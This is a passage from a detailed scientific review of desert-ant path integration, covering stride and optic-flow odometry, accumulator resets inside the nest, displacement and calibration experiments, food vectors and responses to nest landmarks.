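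These averages are a rough guide, because ants take longer strides when they are larger or running faster. The 2007 paper corrects for both by scaling strides to body size and comparing all the ants at 20 strides per second. After these corrections, the ants with the shortest legs were predicted to run 27.7 per cent less far than normal ants, but they ran 43.6 per cent less far. Ants without feet were predicted to run 15.1 per cent less far and ran 31.9 per cent less far. Ants on stilts were predicted to run 31.5 per cent farther and ran 50 per cent farther.

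In every group, the search centre was about 1.75 m farther from the correct distance than predicted from the change in stride. Clumsiness or slipping would have shortened all the runs, but the ants on stilts ran too far. The 2006 paper raised its prediction for the ants on stilts to 14.25 m by assuming that they could run at 0.48 m per second, with correspondingly longer strides. That assumption is hard to reconcile with their actual average of 0.29 m per second.

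The 2007 paper suggests that the ants also use optic flow, the streaming of the image across the eye as an animal moves. An ant on stumps has its eyes closer to the ground, so the ground streams past faster. If the ant uses this to judge distance, it will stop even earlier than its strides alone would make it. For an ant on stilts, the ground streams past more slowly, so the ant should run even farther. Optic flow would therefore produce errors in the right directions, but whether it could produce errors this large is less clear.

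Ronacher and Wehner (1995), in *Desert ants Cataglyphis fortis use self-induced optic flow to measure distances travelled*, had tested the effect by running a patterned belt under a transparent channel floor. When the belt moved in the same direction as the ant, the pattern passed under it more slowly. An ant that relied on vision alone should then have run

10 m · v(ant) / (v(ant) − v(belt))

With the ant moving at 25 cm per second and the belt at 15.5 cm per second, this comes to about 26 m. Wittlinger and colleagues report that the ants actually walked 11.24 m. The ants overran by 1.24 m instead of 16 m, so the researchers estimated that optic flow contributed just under 8 per cent. They expected it to contribute even less over the ants' own fine sand, so they left the extra 1.75 m unexplained.

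Ants correct for slope when they measure distance, so they do more than count strides. Ronacher describes ants that learned to reach a feeder over a row of steep hills, walking 10 m to cover a ground distance of 6 m. On level ground, they searched for the nest at about 6 m. Researchers have not found the sense that ants use to make this correction. Ants still corrected for slope after researchers shaved the hair fields that register the angles of several joints, or immobilized the joints.

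### Ants that ride

A walking ant's strides and optic flow normally go together, so testing whether optic flow alone is enough to measure distance requires moving the ant without letting it walk. Seidl, Knaden and Wehner (2006), in *Desert ants*, clamped zero-vector ants of *C. fortis* into a pipette tip with their heads sticking out, mounted the tip on a small trolley and pushed it 4 m through a striped channel at the ants' usual running speed. If the ants had registered the ride, they should have searched 4 m back towards its start, but they searched around the point of release. After five rides totalling 20 m, the search had shifted by only about half a metre, and in the wrong direction. Seidl and colleagues concluded that ants use optic flow to measure distance only while walking.

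Ants of a related species, *C. bicolor*, do register a ride when a nestmate carries them. A colony occupies several nests, and experienced foragers carry indoor workers from one to another. The carried ant curls up facing its carrier, so it sees the ground moving past in reverse. If it loses its carrier, it must rely only on what it registered during the ride to find its way home.

In *Optic flow odometry operates independently of stride integration in carried ants*, Pfeffer and Wittlinger (2016) connected two nests by a channel, separated each carried ant from its carrier after 10 m, and released the carried ant in a parallel channel. The 21 ants first searched near the release point, presumably for their carriers. They then headed in the direction of the nest they had come from and searched again after about 9.6 m. Ants with paint over the lower halves of their eyes, both while being carried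 and after release, never made this second search.

Pfeffer and Wittlinger let another group see during the ride, then covered the lower halves of the ants' eyes before releasing them. These ants could still use their step integrators, which are enough to bring a forager home with its eyes covered, but they searched only around the release point. Apparently, the step integrator cannot use distance that an ant has measured by eye.

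The results from the trolley and from the carried ants seem to contradict each other. The experiments used different species, but Pfeffer and Wittlinger emphasize the kind of transport, since being carried by a nestmate is part of the ants' normal life. Whichever difference explains the results, an ant can measure distance without walking.

### When steps and sight disagree

In *Two distance memories in desert ants*, Wolf, Wittlinger and Pfeffer (2018) studied how the two measures work together in walking foragers of *C. fortis*. The ants walked 10 m to a feeder and ran home in a longer parallel channel. The experimenters painted over the lower halves of the ants' eyes for different parts of the trip.

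| Lower eyes covered | Number of ants | Median search centre |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 26 | 10.75 m |
| On both trips | 26 | 11.30 m |
| On the way out only | 91 | 9.80 m |
| On the way home only | 39 | 5.70 m |
| On the way home until the first turn | 26 | 15.80 m |

Ants that could not see the ground on either trip judged the distance well, so strides alone are enough to measure it. But ants that could not see the ground only on the way home searched at 5.70 m, even though they had taken normal strides in both directions. When the experimenters removed the covers as soon as an ant began to search, it ran on past the fictive nest. The distance in the ant's visual memory seems to have stayed at 10 m while the eyes were covered, and to have started decreasing when the ant could see again.

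Wolf and colleagues consider two explanations. One is that strides and vision might each contribute a share of the run home, about 0.6 from strides and 0.4 from vision. An ant with covered eyes would then run only the strides' share, about 6 m of a 10 m run. Vision should have added the remaining 4 m after the covers came off, but the ants searched about 8 m beyond the place where they regained their sight. For this explanation to hold, the shares would have to change with the situation.

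The other possibility is that the measures compete, and the fuller memory makes the emptier one run down faster. With the visual memory stuck at 10 m, the step memory would have to run down about 1.7 times as fast as usual to reach zero after 6 m. But if the same factor applied after the covers came off, the second run should have been about 6 m long, and it was 8 m. Wolf and colleagues don't decide between the two possibilities, and suggest that the ant may even have two separate path integrators.

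Their results also make optic flow a better candidate for the unexplained 1.75 m in the stilts experiment. Wolf and colleagues, too, used a floor of fine grey sand, yet covering the ants' eyes on the way home shortened the run by almost half. Ants evidently get a good deal of visual information even from a floor like that.

### Where the ant stops

An ant on stilts reaches the fictive nest at the 10 m mark of the test channel, which looks the same everywhere, and runs on for another 5 m. It behaves as if, from the start of the trip home, it had recorded only two-thirds of the distance it walked.

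Comparing the two tests suggests that the stilts changed the ant's estimate of distance rather than its stopping rule. If the stilts had only made the ant slower to give up the straight run, ants that had also walked out on them should have run too far as well, but they stopped near 10 m. The short runs of *Melophorus*, by contrast, could reflect a change in either the estimate or the stopping rule.

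Ants with longer legs also searched more widely. In the first test, the peak of the search was 8.3 m wide at half its height for ants on stilts, 6.0 m for normal ants and 4.1 m for those with the shortest legs. The 2007 paper treats the width as a sign of the ant's uncertainty, which should grow with stride length. The ant may also measure its search loops with the same step integrator it uses for the run home.

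The stilts experiment, like displacement, does not settle whether the ant stores a separate target. But in both experiments, where the ant stops depends on a measure inside it. The same is true of the ants with covered eyes, which stopped running after a median of 7.65 m, with nothing in the channel to stop them, and continued once they could use their visual measure again.

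## Ants made to run away from their nest

A zero-vector ant that an experimenter carries from the nest entrance back to the feeder has no vector to guide it home. But if the route has familiar landmarks, the ant can follow them home a second time, and *Landmarks or panoramas* reports that ants do this readily. Andel and Wehner (2004), in *Path integration in desert ants, Cataglyphis*, used such repeated runs to test whether the accumulator keeps counting past zero, and what an ant does then without landmarks to follow.

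### Counting past zero

The ants (*C. bicolor*) had learned to run between nest and feeder through a channel lined with black pillars. The experimenters then released them in a test channel that ran in the same direction but had no pillars. In his 2008 review, Wehner describes three groups. The experimenters caught the first group at the feeder and the second at the nest, before the ants could go in. They also caught the third group at the nest, but put these ants back at the feeder, let them follow the pillars home again, and caught them at the nest a second time. The ants were still carrying their food when they entered the test channel, so they were presumably still trying to get home.

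The first group ran in the home direction. The second searched evenly on both sides of the release point. The third ran opposite to the first, in the direction that leads from the nest to the feeder.

Some simple bookkeeping accounts for all three results. Let the distance from feeder to nest be 1, and count vectors that point in the home direction as positive. An ant that has just walked to the feeder has a home vector of +1. Each run along the pillars takes away 1 and being carried takes away nothing, so after *n* runs from feeder to nest the home vector is

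C = 1 − n

| Runs from feeder to nest | Place of capture | Home vector | Expected course in the test channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Feeder | +1 | One length in the home direction |
| 1 | Nest entrance | 0 | Search around the release point |
| 2 | Nest entrance | −1 | One length away from home |
| 3 | Nest entrance | −2 | Two lengths away from home |

The three groups went in the directions given in the first three rows. The last row extends the sum by one run, and Andel and Wehner conclude that the mismatch keeps growing as an ant repeats the route. An ant with a vector of −1 is in the same state as one that has overshot its nest by the whole length of the route, and turning back would be right if it really had overshot.

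Andel and Wehner themselves used a slightly different model, in which the accumulator starts at zero at the feeder and counts up to a stored value of 1 at the nest. After the second run it reads 2, so the ant has to go back by 1. Both models give the same result, so the ants' runs cannot show which is right.

During the second run, the vector pointed back towards the feeder and grew with every step, yet the ants followed the pillars all the way to the nest. The landmarks kept the ants from following the vector, but the accumulator continued to update it. *Desert ant navigation* describes a similar case in which a familiar row of black cylinders led away from the course of the home vector. About half the ants ignored the cylinders and followed the vector from the start. The others followed the cylinders first, but when they left the row they headed straight for the nest's location as indicated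 by the vector.

When the experimenters drove the vector to negative values that an ant would never reach in nature, the ants suddenly stopped in the test channel, dropped their food and stood motionless. They hardly tried to escape when the experimenter approached. Wehner connects this behavior with the extreme vector, but these ants had also been captured more often than the others, so the handling may have contributed.

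### What the ants had not learned

By the time of the test, the ants had made more than 50 training runs, and home had always lain in the same direction from the feeder. Andel and Wehner conclude that the ants went only by the state of their accumulator and did not rely on a stored fact such as "the nest is always south of the feeder". An ant with a habit of running south, or one following the rule "with food, run south", would have run south in the test channel after any number of repeats. Memory of the pillars could not have turned the ants round either, because if it had worked at all without the pillars in view, it would have sent them towards home.

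The third group had been captured once more than the second. Disturbance might make an ant run erratically, but it is hard to see why it would send a whole group in one particular direction. A more specific explanation is backtracking, in which a lost ant heads back the way it came. Wystrach, Schwarz and colleagues (2013), in *Backtracking behaviour in lost ants*, describe this as an additional strategy in the ants' repertoire. *Directed retreat and navigational mechanisms in trail following Formica obscuripes* reports that *F. obscuripes* foragers on unfamiliar ground kept to the homeward direction if they had more than half the trail still to go, but began to head the opposite way once they had covered half of it. *Ants' navigation in an unfamiliar environment is influenced by their experience* also reports that zero-vector ants seemed to drift back toward the feeder, though only in the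 second 10 m of their path.

An ant taken from the nest entrance would run the same way as the third group if it were backtracking. But the second group also came from the nest entrance, and it searched evenly in both directions. Backtracking could therefore explain the result only if the second run or the second capture made ants much more likely to backtrack. Unlike the accumulator account, it also gives no reason to expect the run to get one length longer with each repetition.

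The third group's behaviour could mean that the ants were heading for the feeder, or that they were heading for the nest but had a wrong estimate of their position. The feeder corresponds to a vector of +1, so an ant that starts at −1 should run two lengths if it is aiming for the feeder, but only one if it is aiming for the nest. An ant with a vector of zero should run one length towards the feeder if the feeder is its target. The second group didn't do that, so capture at the nest had evidently not changed the ants' target. If one more run along the pillars changed only the third group's estimate, that is enough to explain their behaviour.

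The reversal rules out a fixed homeward direction, but it does not rule out a map on which the ant uses its accumulator to locate itself. If an ant had such a map, with the nest south of the feeder, its accumulator would place it one length south of the nest after two runs. It would then run north, as the real ants did in this example.

The events before the test are better evidence against a map. The experimenters had put the ant back at a feeder it knew well, and it recognised the route from there well enough to follow it. If the ant had a map showing where the feeder was, it could have corrected its vector to +1 there. It would then have reached the nest with a vector of zero and searched in the test channel like the second group. Instead it ran away from the nest, so recognising the route had not corrected its vector.

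In Wehner's model, an ant keeps a copy of the vector between the feeder and the nest and reverses it to find the feeder again. The ant therefore remembers the direction from the feeder to the nest, but it seems unable to use this to work out its own position.

Cruse and Wehner (2011), in *No Need for a Cognitive Map*, built a simulated agent that can compare its current vector with a stored one but cannot subtract one stored vector from another. It can still take a short cut between two feeding sites that it has only visited from the nest. Suppose site A is 10 m east of the nest and site B is 10 m north. An agent that walks to A and finds no food has a current vector of (10, 0) and a stored vector for B of (0, 10). The difference, (−10, 10), leads straight to B. If an experimenter had carried the agent from the nest to A, its current vector would still be zero, so it would walk 10 m north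 from A and miss B. Taking a new short cut is therefore not enough to show that an animal has a map.

### Familiar places do not correct the sum

An ant that an experimenter places at the feeder has not arrived in the usual way, so it might not treat the feeder as the familiar place. A stricter test near Mahares avoided this problem by letting *C. fortis* ants walk to the feeder. The ants learned an L-shaped route through channels, with a plain first leg and a second leg marked by buckets that they had to pass through. After at least four days of training, the experimenters changed the length of the first leg and left the second unchanged. They then caught the ants at the feeder and released them on open ground. If the buckets or the feeder had reset the accumulator, the ants should have run their usual vector home; otherwise, their run should have matched the changed route.

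The clearest result came from ants trained with a first leg of 6 m and a second of 2 m. They ran an average of 5.3 m before searching. After the experimenters lengthened the first leg to 12 m, ants from the same nest ran an average of 10.9 m, and their heading shifted by about 8 degrees in the expected direction. At another nest, shortening the first leg from 8 m to 4 m reduced the average run from 6.6 m to 4.0 m.

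The third nest gave a less clear result. Lengthening the first leg from 4 m to 8 m increased the average run only from 4.1 m to 5.5 m, less than the experimenters had expected. Ants from this nest that were retrained on the longer route ran 6.2 m, which was not significantly farther. This argues against explaining the short runs as a partial return to the old vector.

The landmarks around the nest do not reset the accumulator either. In another experiment, four large black cylinders stood around the entrance during training. The experimenters then moved ants from the feeder to unfamiliar ground and let them run to the fictive nest. Once the ants began to search there, the experimenters set up the cylinders a few metres to one side. The ants went straight to them and searched where the entrance should have been. When the experimenters took the cylinders away, the ants returned to the fictive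 nest.

### What entering the nest changes

Wehner concludes that an ant can reset its accumulator only once it has gone inside the nest. The evidence comes from *C. fortis* ants that had learned to visit a feeder 8 m south of their nest. The experimenters caught 15 of them at the feeder and released them less than 2 cm from the nest entrance. All 15 ran north, past the nest, and began to search about 8 m beyond it. One stumbled into the entrance hole first, but it hurried out again and ran off its vector like the rest.

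Spehr and colleagues found that a home vector left over from foraging stops ants from following the carbon dioxide plume of a nest. This may explain why an ant would leave the nest it is trying to reach. The researchers suggest that ignoring the plume keeps ants from entering other colonies' nests on the way home, which would be dangerous.

The experimenters who had released the 15 ants at the entrance also made 20 ants from the feeder go inside, by holding them under an upturned jar over the entrance until all had entered. The result was quite different. Within six hours, 17 came out again and headed south towards the feeder. The change cannot be due to the vector fading, because Ziegler and Wehner's captive ants kept their vectors for days.

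These 17 ants took winding paths and could have used scents or landmarks to find the feeder. To rule out such cues, the experimenters fitted a round wooden arena, 1 m across, over a nest, with a feeder about half a metre from the central entrance. While the trained ants were in the feeder, they turned the arena by 180 degrees, then tipped the ants into the nest. When the 20 ants came out, they headed on average in the compass direction they had learned. Any scents or marks on the arena would have led them the opposite way.

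In Wehner's model, both the target and the accumulator's estimate must have changed inside the nest. The ants now headed for the feeder, so they had a new target. If the accumulator had kept its old estimate, that estimate would already have matched the stored vector for the feeder, and the ants should have searched around the nest entrance. Their run towards the feeder therefore suggests that the accumulator had returned to zero.

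The experimenters then tested which signals from the nest reset the accumulator. They put 20 trained ants from the feeder into small cages with mesh ends and left them in the darkened nest entrance for five minutes. The ants could smell the nest and touch its walls and their nestmates with their antennae. After the experimenters opened the cages, four ants went into the nest. The other 16 ran north for an average of 7.2 m, so smell and touch at the entrance had not been enough to reset their accumulators.

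The 15 ants at the entrance show that an ant can be at its nest without registering that it has arrived. A displaced ant searching at a fictive nest has the opposite problem, since its accumulator reads zero but the nest is somewhere else. Entering the nest at the end of each trip corrects the accumulator so that it matches the ant's position again. Without this correction, an ant that had used landmarks to reach the nest with its accumulator half a metre off would carry that error into its next trip to the feeder and add new errors to it.

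## Ants displaced day after day, and ants heading for food

When a displaced ant finds its nest, its accumulator reading is wrong. If an experimenter carried it 7.5 m east before it started home, its accumulator puts it 7.5 m west of the nest when it is at the entrance. Going inside erases that reading, but the ant could first use it as evidence of where the nest lay relative to the end of its homeward run. An ant that met the same mismatch on every trip might learn to run straight home.

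### The same displacement all day

Wehner, Gallizzi and colleagues (2002), in *Calibration processes in desert ant navigation*, tested this near Mahares with open-jaw training, in which an ant walks out to one place and starts home from another. In the main series, *C. fortis* ants walked to a feeder 5 m south of their nest. Whenever an ant arrived, the experimenters carried it 7.5 m east in a covered tube and let it find its way home. Most ants soon came out again and walked back to the feeder, where the experimenters caught them again. Individual ants made between 18 and 55 of these trips, all within one day because ants lose some of their memory for direction overnight. A displacement of 10 m was too far, because those ants searched for half an hour or longer and, once home, usually stayed there for the rest of the day.

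Strong winds on the salt pans can displace an ant in much the same way, and they tend to blow in the same direction all day. An ant blown east in the morning will probably be blown east again in the afternoon, so learning a correction quickly could help, as long as the ant could drop it just as quickly when the wind changed. Ants in a covered tube feel no wind, so the experiment tests what they can learn from the mismatch alone.

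From the release point, the fictive nest was 5 m due north, and the real nest was 9 m away, about 56 degrees west of north. An ant that learned nothing should keep heading north, and one that learned the direct way home should head toward the real nest. An ant that gave equal weight to its outbound trip and its way home should aim for the point midway between the two nests, about 36 degrees west of north.

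On their first trip, the ants headed for the fictive nest. By the third or fourth trip, their course had shifted towards the real nest by an average of only 9.6 degrees, and dozens of further trips did not change it. Over a 5 m run, that shift moves the endpoint by about 0.8 m, whereas the full correction would have been 7.5 m.

A single undisturbed walk home undid the shift. When the experimenters displaced the ants again on the next trip, the ants headed almost straight for the fictive nest. The same happened on a test field 75 m away, so the ants were not simply responding to marks on the ground near the nest.

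On the first trip the ants searched equally on both sides of the fictive nest, but from the second trip on they searched more on the side where the real nest was. Their total path home became much shorter after the first trip and then levelled off. On the 18th trip it still averaged 37.2 m, more than four times the direct distance.

To check that nothing around the nest was attracting the ants, the experimenters let some of them walk home undisturbed after five displacements, caught them at the entrance and released them on the test field. These ants had no home vector left to run, but they still searched more to the west, the direction of the nest from where their earlier runs had ended. This bias was gone after the next undisturbed trip.

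After more than 50 displacements, the ants still ran a straight course and then searched. None learned the direct line home. Their courses to the feeder and back stayed exactly opposite, so an ant whose homeward course had turned by 10 degrees also set out for the feeder 10 degrees off. One ant never shifted its course.

Past trips have even less influence on how far an ant runs. In *Behavioral ecology of odometric memories in desert ants*, Cheng, Narendra and Wehner (2006) let ants make five trips to a feeder 6 m along a channel and then one to a feeder at 12 m. In the test channel, these ants first turned round after an average of 11.3 m. Ants that had made five trips of 12 m and then one of 6 m turned after 7.2 m. Cheng and colleagues had expected this, because natural foraging trips all end in different places and averaging them would lead the ant astray. They also describe an earlier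 experiment in which ants walked 6 m out but always had to walk 12 m to get home. The ants kept running about 6 m, but their search then drifted farther along the channel.

So the real position of the nest does affect the ant's later trips, but mostly by changing where it searches.

### Running back to a feeder

An ant leaves its nest with its accumulator at zero, and can still run straight to a feeder that it knows. Collett and colleagues explain this with the same kind of comparison as in Wehner's model, here between the accumulator's current reading and the one that the ant recalls from the feeder. If *G* is the recalled reading and *X* the current one, both written as positions relative to the nest, the ant should move along

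F = G − X

and it has arrived when *F* is zero.

The ant from the earlier example found food 8 m east and 6 m north of its nest, so *G* is (8, 6). At the nest, *X* is (0, 0), and *F* is 10 m long and points 37 degrees north of east. If a wall forces the ant to walk 4 m due east first, *X* becomes (4, 0) and *F* becomes (4, 6). The ant should then turn to 56 degrees north of east and run 7.2 m to reach the feeder.

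But perhaps the ant has learned only a run, such as "10 m at 37 degrees north of east", and has no record of where the feeder is. After passing the wall, it would then return to a heading of 37 degrees. If it ran only the 6 m it had left, it would stop about 2.5 m from the feeder, and if it ran the full 10 m, it would stop 4 m away. An ant's path can show whether it has learned the run or the feeder's location only if the ant has left its usual line.

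Collett and colleagues tested this with ants trained in their 15 m channel, which ran roughly east. They removed the feeder and shortened the channel, so that the ants came out onto open ground partway. When the short channel pointed in its usual direction, 21 ants ran on at an average bearing of 84 degrees. When the experimenters turned it by 38 degrees, 28 ants ran at 58 degrees. Ants that had learned only a direction should have gone back to about 84 degrees, but these ants turned about 26 degrees farther, towards where the feeder would have been, though not quite far enough to hit it.

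This experiment provides weaker evidence about distance. If the ants were following *F*, they should have slowed or turned back near the feeder's position, where *F* passes through zero. Instead, they kept going in a roughly steady direction for as long as the experimenters watched. This may have been because the ground was unfamiliar, since the ants had previously seen only the inside of the channel.

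Ants on more familiar ground do search in the right place. In *Re-Visiting of Plentiful Food Sources and Food Search Strategies in Desert Ants*, Wolf, Wittlinger and Bolek (2012) removed a full feeder that ants had visited just once, 10 m from the nest on open desert. The ants' next search for food centred on the spot where the feeder had been.

A small detour would not have ruled out a learned direction. Hadjitofi, Messerich and colleagues (2025), in *Honeybees express foodward flight vectors after a detour*, sent honeybees through a 2 m tunnel that pointed up to 45 degrees away from a feeder 12.4 m off. After a 45-degree detour, a bee returning to its old bearing should turn by 45 degrees, and a bee heading for the feeder's position should turn by 52 degrees. The bees turned towards the feeder, but individual bearings varied too widely for the researchers to tell which of the two the bees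 were doing from a 7-degree difference.

Giving ants two feeders is another way to distinguish heading for a place from repeating a run. In *Vector-based navigation in desert ants*, Voegeli, Sommer and colleagues (2024) trained ants to visit feeder A, 4.5 m from the nest, and feeder B, 5.7 m from it, through channels 45 degrees apart. They then removed A and opened a channel that crossed A's position and led to B on one side. Of 60 ants, 40 made their first turn on B's side. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven between 1 and 2 per cent of the time. Of 17 ants that knew only A, 8 made their first turn on the left and 9 on the right.

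The ants had never walked from A to B, and Voegeli and colleagues conclude that they were aiming for B's stored position. But the ants' choice of side doesn't prove this. The new channel was at right angles to the one leading to A, so an ant that set off from A in the direction it had learned for B would also have gone to the correct side.

The distances are better evidence. A channel narrows the ant's view of the sky, which distorts its compass by an amount that depends on the time of day. Voegeli and colleagues calculated where this distortion should have led each ant to expect B, and found that the searches peaked closer to those places than to B's true position, 4.1 m along the channel. If the ants had just repeated a run of 5.7 m, the time of day should not have mattered.

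### Correcting both courses at once

Collett and colleagues also trained ants on a one-way circuit, in which the ants walked to the feeder through a channel leading north-east. The experimenters then carried them south to a second channel, which led north-west to the nest. After several days, ants released from the feeder onto open ground ran almost due west, at 267 degrees, and ants leaving the nest for food ran almost due east, at 93 degrees. Each course was a compromise between the two channels, and the courses were nearly opposite, as in the open-jaw experiment.

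If the ants had stored an average of the outward and return trips as the feeder's position, that would explain the new course to the food. It would not explain why the course home changed too. Collett and colleagues argue that the accumulator itself could not have produced the change, which must therefore lie in the stored reading or in the comparison. They add a learned correction, *D*:

F = G − X + D

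When the ant reaches the nest and finds a mismatch, *D* grows to reduce it. But on the next trip, the same correction makes the ant miss the feeder, and *D* shrinks again. The ant ends up on a course somewhere in between.

This also happens to ants that aren't carried. In another test, ants walked 10 m north-east through a channel and then 10 m north-west across open ground to food, and were free to go straight home. A bend like this produces the systematic errors described earlier, so the ants reached the nest with a mismatch every time. When they later left the channel on their way to the food, they followed a faulty vector even though the ground was familiar, heading too far clockwise and beginning to search after an average of 6.9 m.

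Le Moël, Stone and colleagues (2019), in *The Central Complex as a Potential Substrate for Vector Based Navigation*, simulated the correction with a model of the central complex, a region of the insect brain. The simulated agent stores the feeder's position in the strengths of 16 connections. If its accumulator is not at zero when it reaches the nest, the remainder is treated as an error, and the strengths change by an adjustable fraction of it. With a fraction of 0.5, the agent's courses to the food resembled those of the ants on the one-way circuit. Smaller fractions kept its courses closer to the original one. The shift of 0.8 m out of 7.5 m in the open-jaw experiment would correspond to a fraction of about 0.1.

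The ants on the one-way circuit had a channel to guide them straight back, but those in the open-jaw experiment had to search. Wolf and colleagues also describe a large correction in ants that got home directly. These ants had walked 20 m to a feeder, but the experimenters released them only 10 m from the nest for the trip home. On their next trip they searched for food about 15 m out, the average of the two distances. Wehner and colleagues suggest that free-running ants may trust the outbound trip more because they spend much longer looking for the nest than for the feeder, but did not test this.

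### A target at zero and a stored target

The formula for reaching a feeder also works for going home, where *G* is (0, 0) and *F* is −*X*. As in the damped-pendulum model, the ant then doesn't need a separately stored target.

In Le Moël and colleagues' model, an ant's brain would need to add little to its homing circuit to reach food as well. The steering circuit always turns the agent in the direction that brings the incoming signal to zero. For the trip home, that signal comes straight from the accumulator. For a trip to food, a memory cell first subtracts the stored reading. At the nest, the circuit then receives the signal it would get if the agent were on the opposite side of the nest from the feeder. It steers the agent in the direction that would lead home from there, which takes it to the food.

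Food vectors are stronger evidence than homing that the ant represents a goal, because they depend on a stored reading. The accumulator is at zero when the ant leaves the nest, whether the food is to the east or to the north, so the feeder's position must be stored elsewhere in the ant. An ant that knows two feeders can set off on two different courses from the same estimate of its own position. Experimenters can't change a homing ant's target in this way while keeping its estimate the same.

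The memory of a feeder also depends on what the ant found there. Wolf and colleagues report that after one visit to a feeder with a single crumb, ants searched widely and mostly beyond the spot. After one visit to a feeder with more than 800 crumbs, they searched close to it. They also searched close to it after five or more visits, even if they had found only one crumb each time. Practice does not make the run home more accurate in this way.

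Homing may involve a stored target too, so the contrast is not absolute. In Collett and colleagues' model, the ant resets its accumulator at both the feeder and the nest, and uses the same stored reading as its target in both directions. This explains why the two courses shift together. Voegeli and colleagues doubt that ants reset anywhere but inside the nest, but any model has to explain the shift in the homeward course. An ant that aimed only for a reading of zero would run to the fictive nest every time, wherever its earlier searches had ended. The open-jaw ants ended their runs slightly closer to the real nest, so they must have used something stored on earlier trips.

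Bumblebees can store home as a target. Patel, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee*, found that walking bumblebees keep several vectors in long-term memory and can recall them at a familiar place to get home. Desert ants do not seem to do this, since being back at the feeder does not restore their home vector.

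## Displaced ants that meet familiar sights, smells or wind

When an experimenter carries *C. fortis* to a test ground, the view hardly changes, because one stretch of bare salt pan looks much like another. The Australian *Melophorus bagoti* lives among grass tussocks, shrubs and scattered trees, so a move of 50 m can change everything it sees. In one experiment, full-vector ants of this species ran on average only 44 per cent of their home vector on unfamiliar ground before they began to search.

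### Why some ants run only part of the vector

*M. bagoti* runs its whole vector in a familiar-looking channel, so misjudged distance does not explain these short runs. Either this species abandons its vector sooner than other species do, or any ant abandons it sooner when the view doesn't match what it has learned.

To separate the two explanations, experimenters ran the same tests on both species. They found an *M. bagoti* colony on a launching field for hot-air balloons near Alice Springs, where the only landmark was a distant line of trees. They trained the ants to visit a feeder 10 m from the nest, then released them on another bare part of the field. These ants fell short by only 16 per cent.

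Views affected *C. fortis* too. Some ants of each species learned their route between two rows of black cylinders, and others trained without cylinders. The experimenters then released both groups on the same bare ground, which matched only the route without cylinders. The ants that had trained with cylinders stopped earlier.

Still, the match between views can't be the whole explanation. On the balloon field, 16 of 18 *M. bagoti* began searching before they reached their nest on an ordinary trip home, although nobody had moved them. Only 2 of 20 *C. fortis* did so on the salt pan. Both species also ran farther when the test was their first encounter with the rows of cylinders, perhaps because the rows guided them.

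The best evidence for the effect of views comes from a single nest of *M. bagoti*. *Ants’ navigation in an unfamiliar environment is influenced by their experience* compares ants on their first visit to a feeder 8 m away with ants that had travelled the route for two days. On the same unfamiliar test ground, the newcomers ran about 80 per cent of their vector and the experienced ants about 40 per cent. Species differences can't explain this. The paper's explanation is that an ant tells strange views from familiar ones more readily once it knows its own surroundings well.

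Ants on strange ground kept searching around a place well short of the fictive nest. The full-length runs in channels suggest that these ants simply stop early, but then their accumulators would still point to the fictive nest several metres ahead, and their searches should drift towards it. The paper suggests that the ant may add a second vector that cancels part of the first, or that its accumulator may have reset to a new zero point partway along. Resetting would be surprising, since *C. fortis* seems to reset only inside the nest. Nobody has tested either idea, but both imply that a strange view changes more than the stopping rule.

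### A nest mark without a nest

Familiar sights can attract an ant to a place where there is no nest. Most of Ziegler and Wehner's captive ants, whose home vectors had long faded, still searched where the nest would have been among copies of the cylinders that had marked it. A flare misleads a heat-seeking missile in much the same way, by giving off heat away from the target.

Magnetic and vibrational cues can also guide the ants' search. In Turkey, experimenters marked the nest entrance of *Cataglyphis noda* with magnets or a vibrating massage rod. They then took ants from the feeder and released them in a test channel, with a copy of the mark 1 m beyond the end of the home vector. These ants searched near the copy, while ants that had never met such a mark searched where their vector ended.

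A copy of a nest mark has much less effect on an ant that still has a long way to run. Bregy, Sommer and Wehner (2008), in *Nest-mark orientation versus vector navigation in desert ants*, placed a black cylinder, 45 cm wide and 41 cm high, right behind the nest entrance of *C. fortis* and trained the ants to a feeder 15 m to the south. They then carried 327 ants to a distant test field and tested each one once, with an identical cylinder set up in various positions.

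The ants spent about 30 per cent of their search in the 4 square metres around the fictive nest when the cylinder stood there, and about 5 per cent when there was no cylinder. When the cylinder stood 5 m beyond the fictive nest, 88.9 per cent of the ants went on and began their search at the cylinder. The share that began at the cylinder was 62.5 per cent when it stood 5 m short of the fictive nest and 29.2 per cent when it stood 10 m short.

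The experimenters also placed the cylinder 3 m to one side of the ants' course. The next table compares the angle by which the ants turned off course with the direct angle, which would have taken them straight from the release point to the cylinder. The direct angles follow from the layout, and the last column is the product of the two columns before it.

| Position of the cylinder along the course | Direct angle to the cylinder | Share of that angle the ants turned | Resulting turn |
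|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 31° | 26.9% | 8° |
| 10 m | 17° | 56.5% | 9° |
| 15 m | 11° | 80.0% | 9° |

Bregy and colleagues conclude from the rising percentages that ants give the landmark more weight as the vector gets shorter. But the ants turned by nearly the same amount each time, and the percentages rise mainly because the direct angle shrinks. The ants also began to drift at a fairly constant distance of about 6 m from the cylinder, so they may simply have responded once it looked large enough.

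Better evidence comes from the tests with the cylinder 3 m to one side of the release point. At that distance it spans about 9 degrees of the ant's view, twice as much as at 6 m. If the ants were responding only to apparent size, they should have gone to it at once. Instead, they veered slightly towards it over the first 4 m, then returned to the direction of their vector. None began to search there, and 37 of 40 never entered the 4 square metres around it. So the ants registered the cylinder but did not treat it as the nest when they still had the whole vector to run.

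*M. bagoti* responds to a nest mark sooner than *C. fortis* does. When the cylinder stood 3 m to the side of the course and a third of the way along it, 15 of 20 *M. bagoti* headed for it, compared with 7 of 15 *C. fortis*.

Ants also learn which marks are worth searching at. Huber and Knaden (2017), in *Homing Ants Get Confused When Nest Cues Are Also Route Cues*, trained *C. fortis* in a channel with a feeder 10 m from the nest and a pair of black cards at the nest entrance. For some ants, five identical pairs also stood along the route. The experimenters caught homing ants 3 m before the nest and released them in a test channel, 4 m before a single pair of cards. Ants that had seen the cards only at the nest searched more closely around them than ants that had also seen them along the route.

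In a further test, the experimenters moved the cards 3 m away from the fictive nest. Ants that knew the cards only from the nest still searched at the cards, but the others now ignored them.

### Courses between two cues

Sometimes the home vector and a familiar panorama indicate different directions home. According to *Ants’ navigation in an unfamiliar environment is influenced by their experience*, ants of *C. fortis*, *M. bagoti* and the European *C. velox* then set off on a course between the two. Suppose that each cue pulls the ant in its own direction with a certain weight. The ant's heading is then the direction of

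w(p) · **p** + w(v) · **v**

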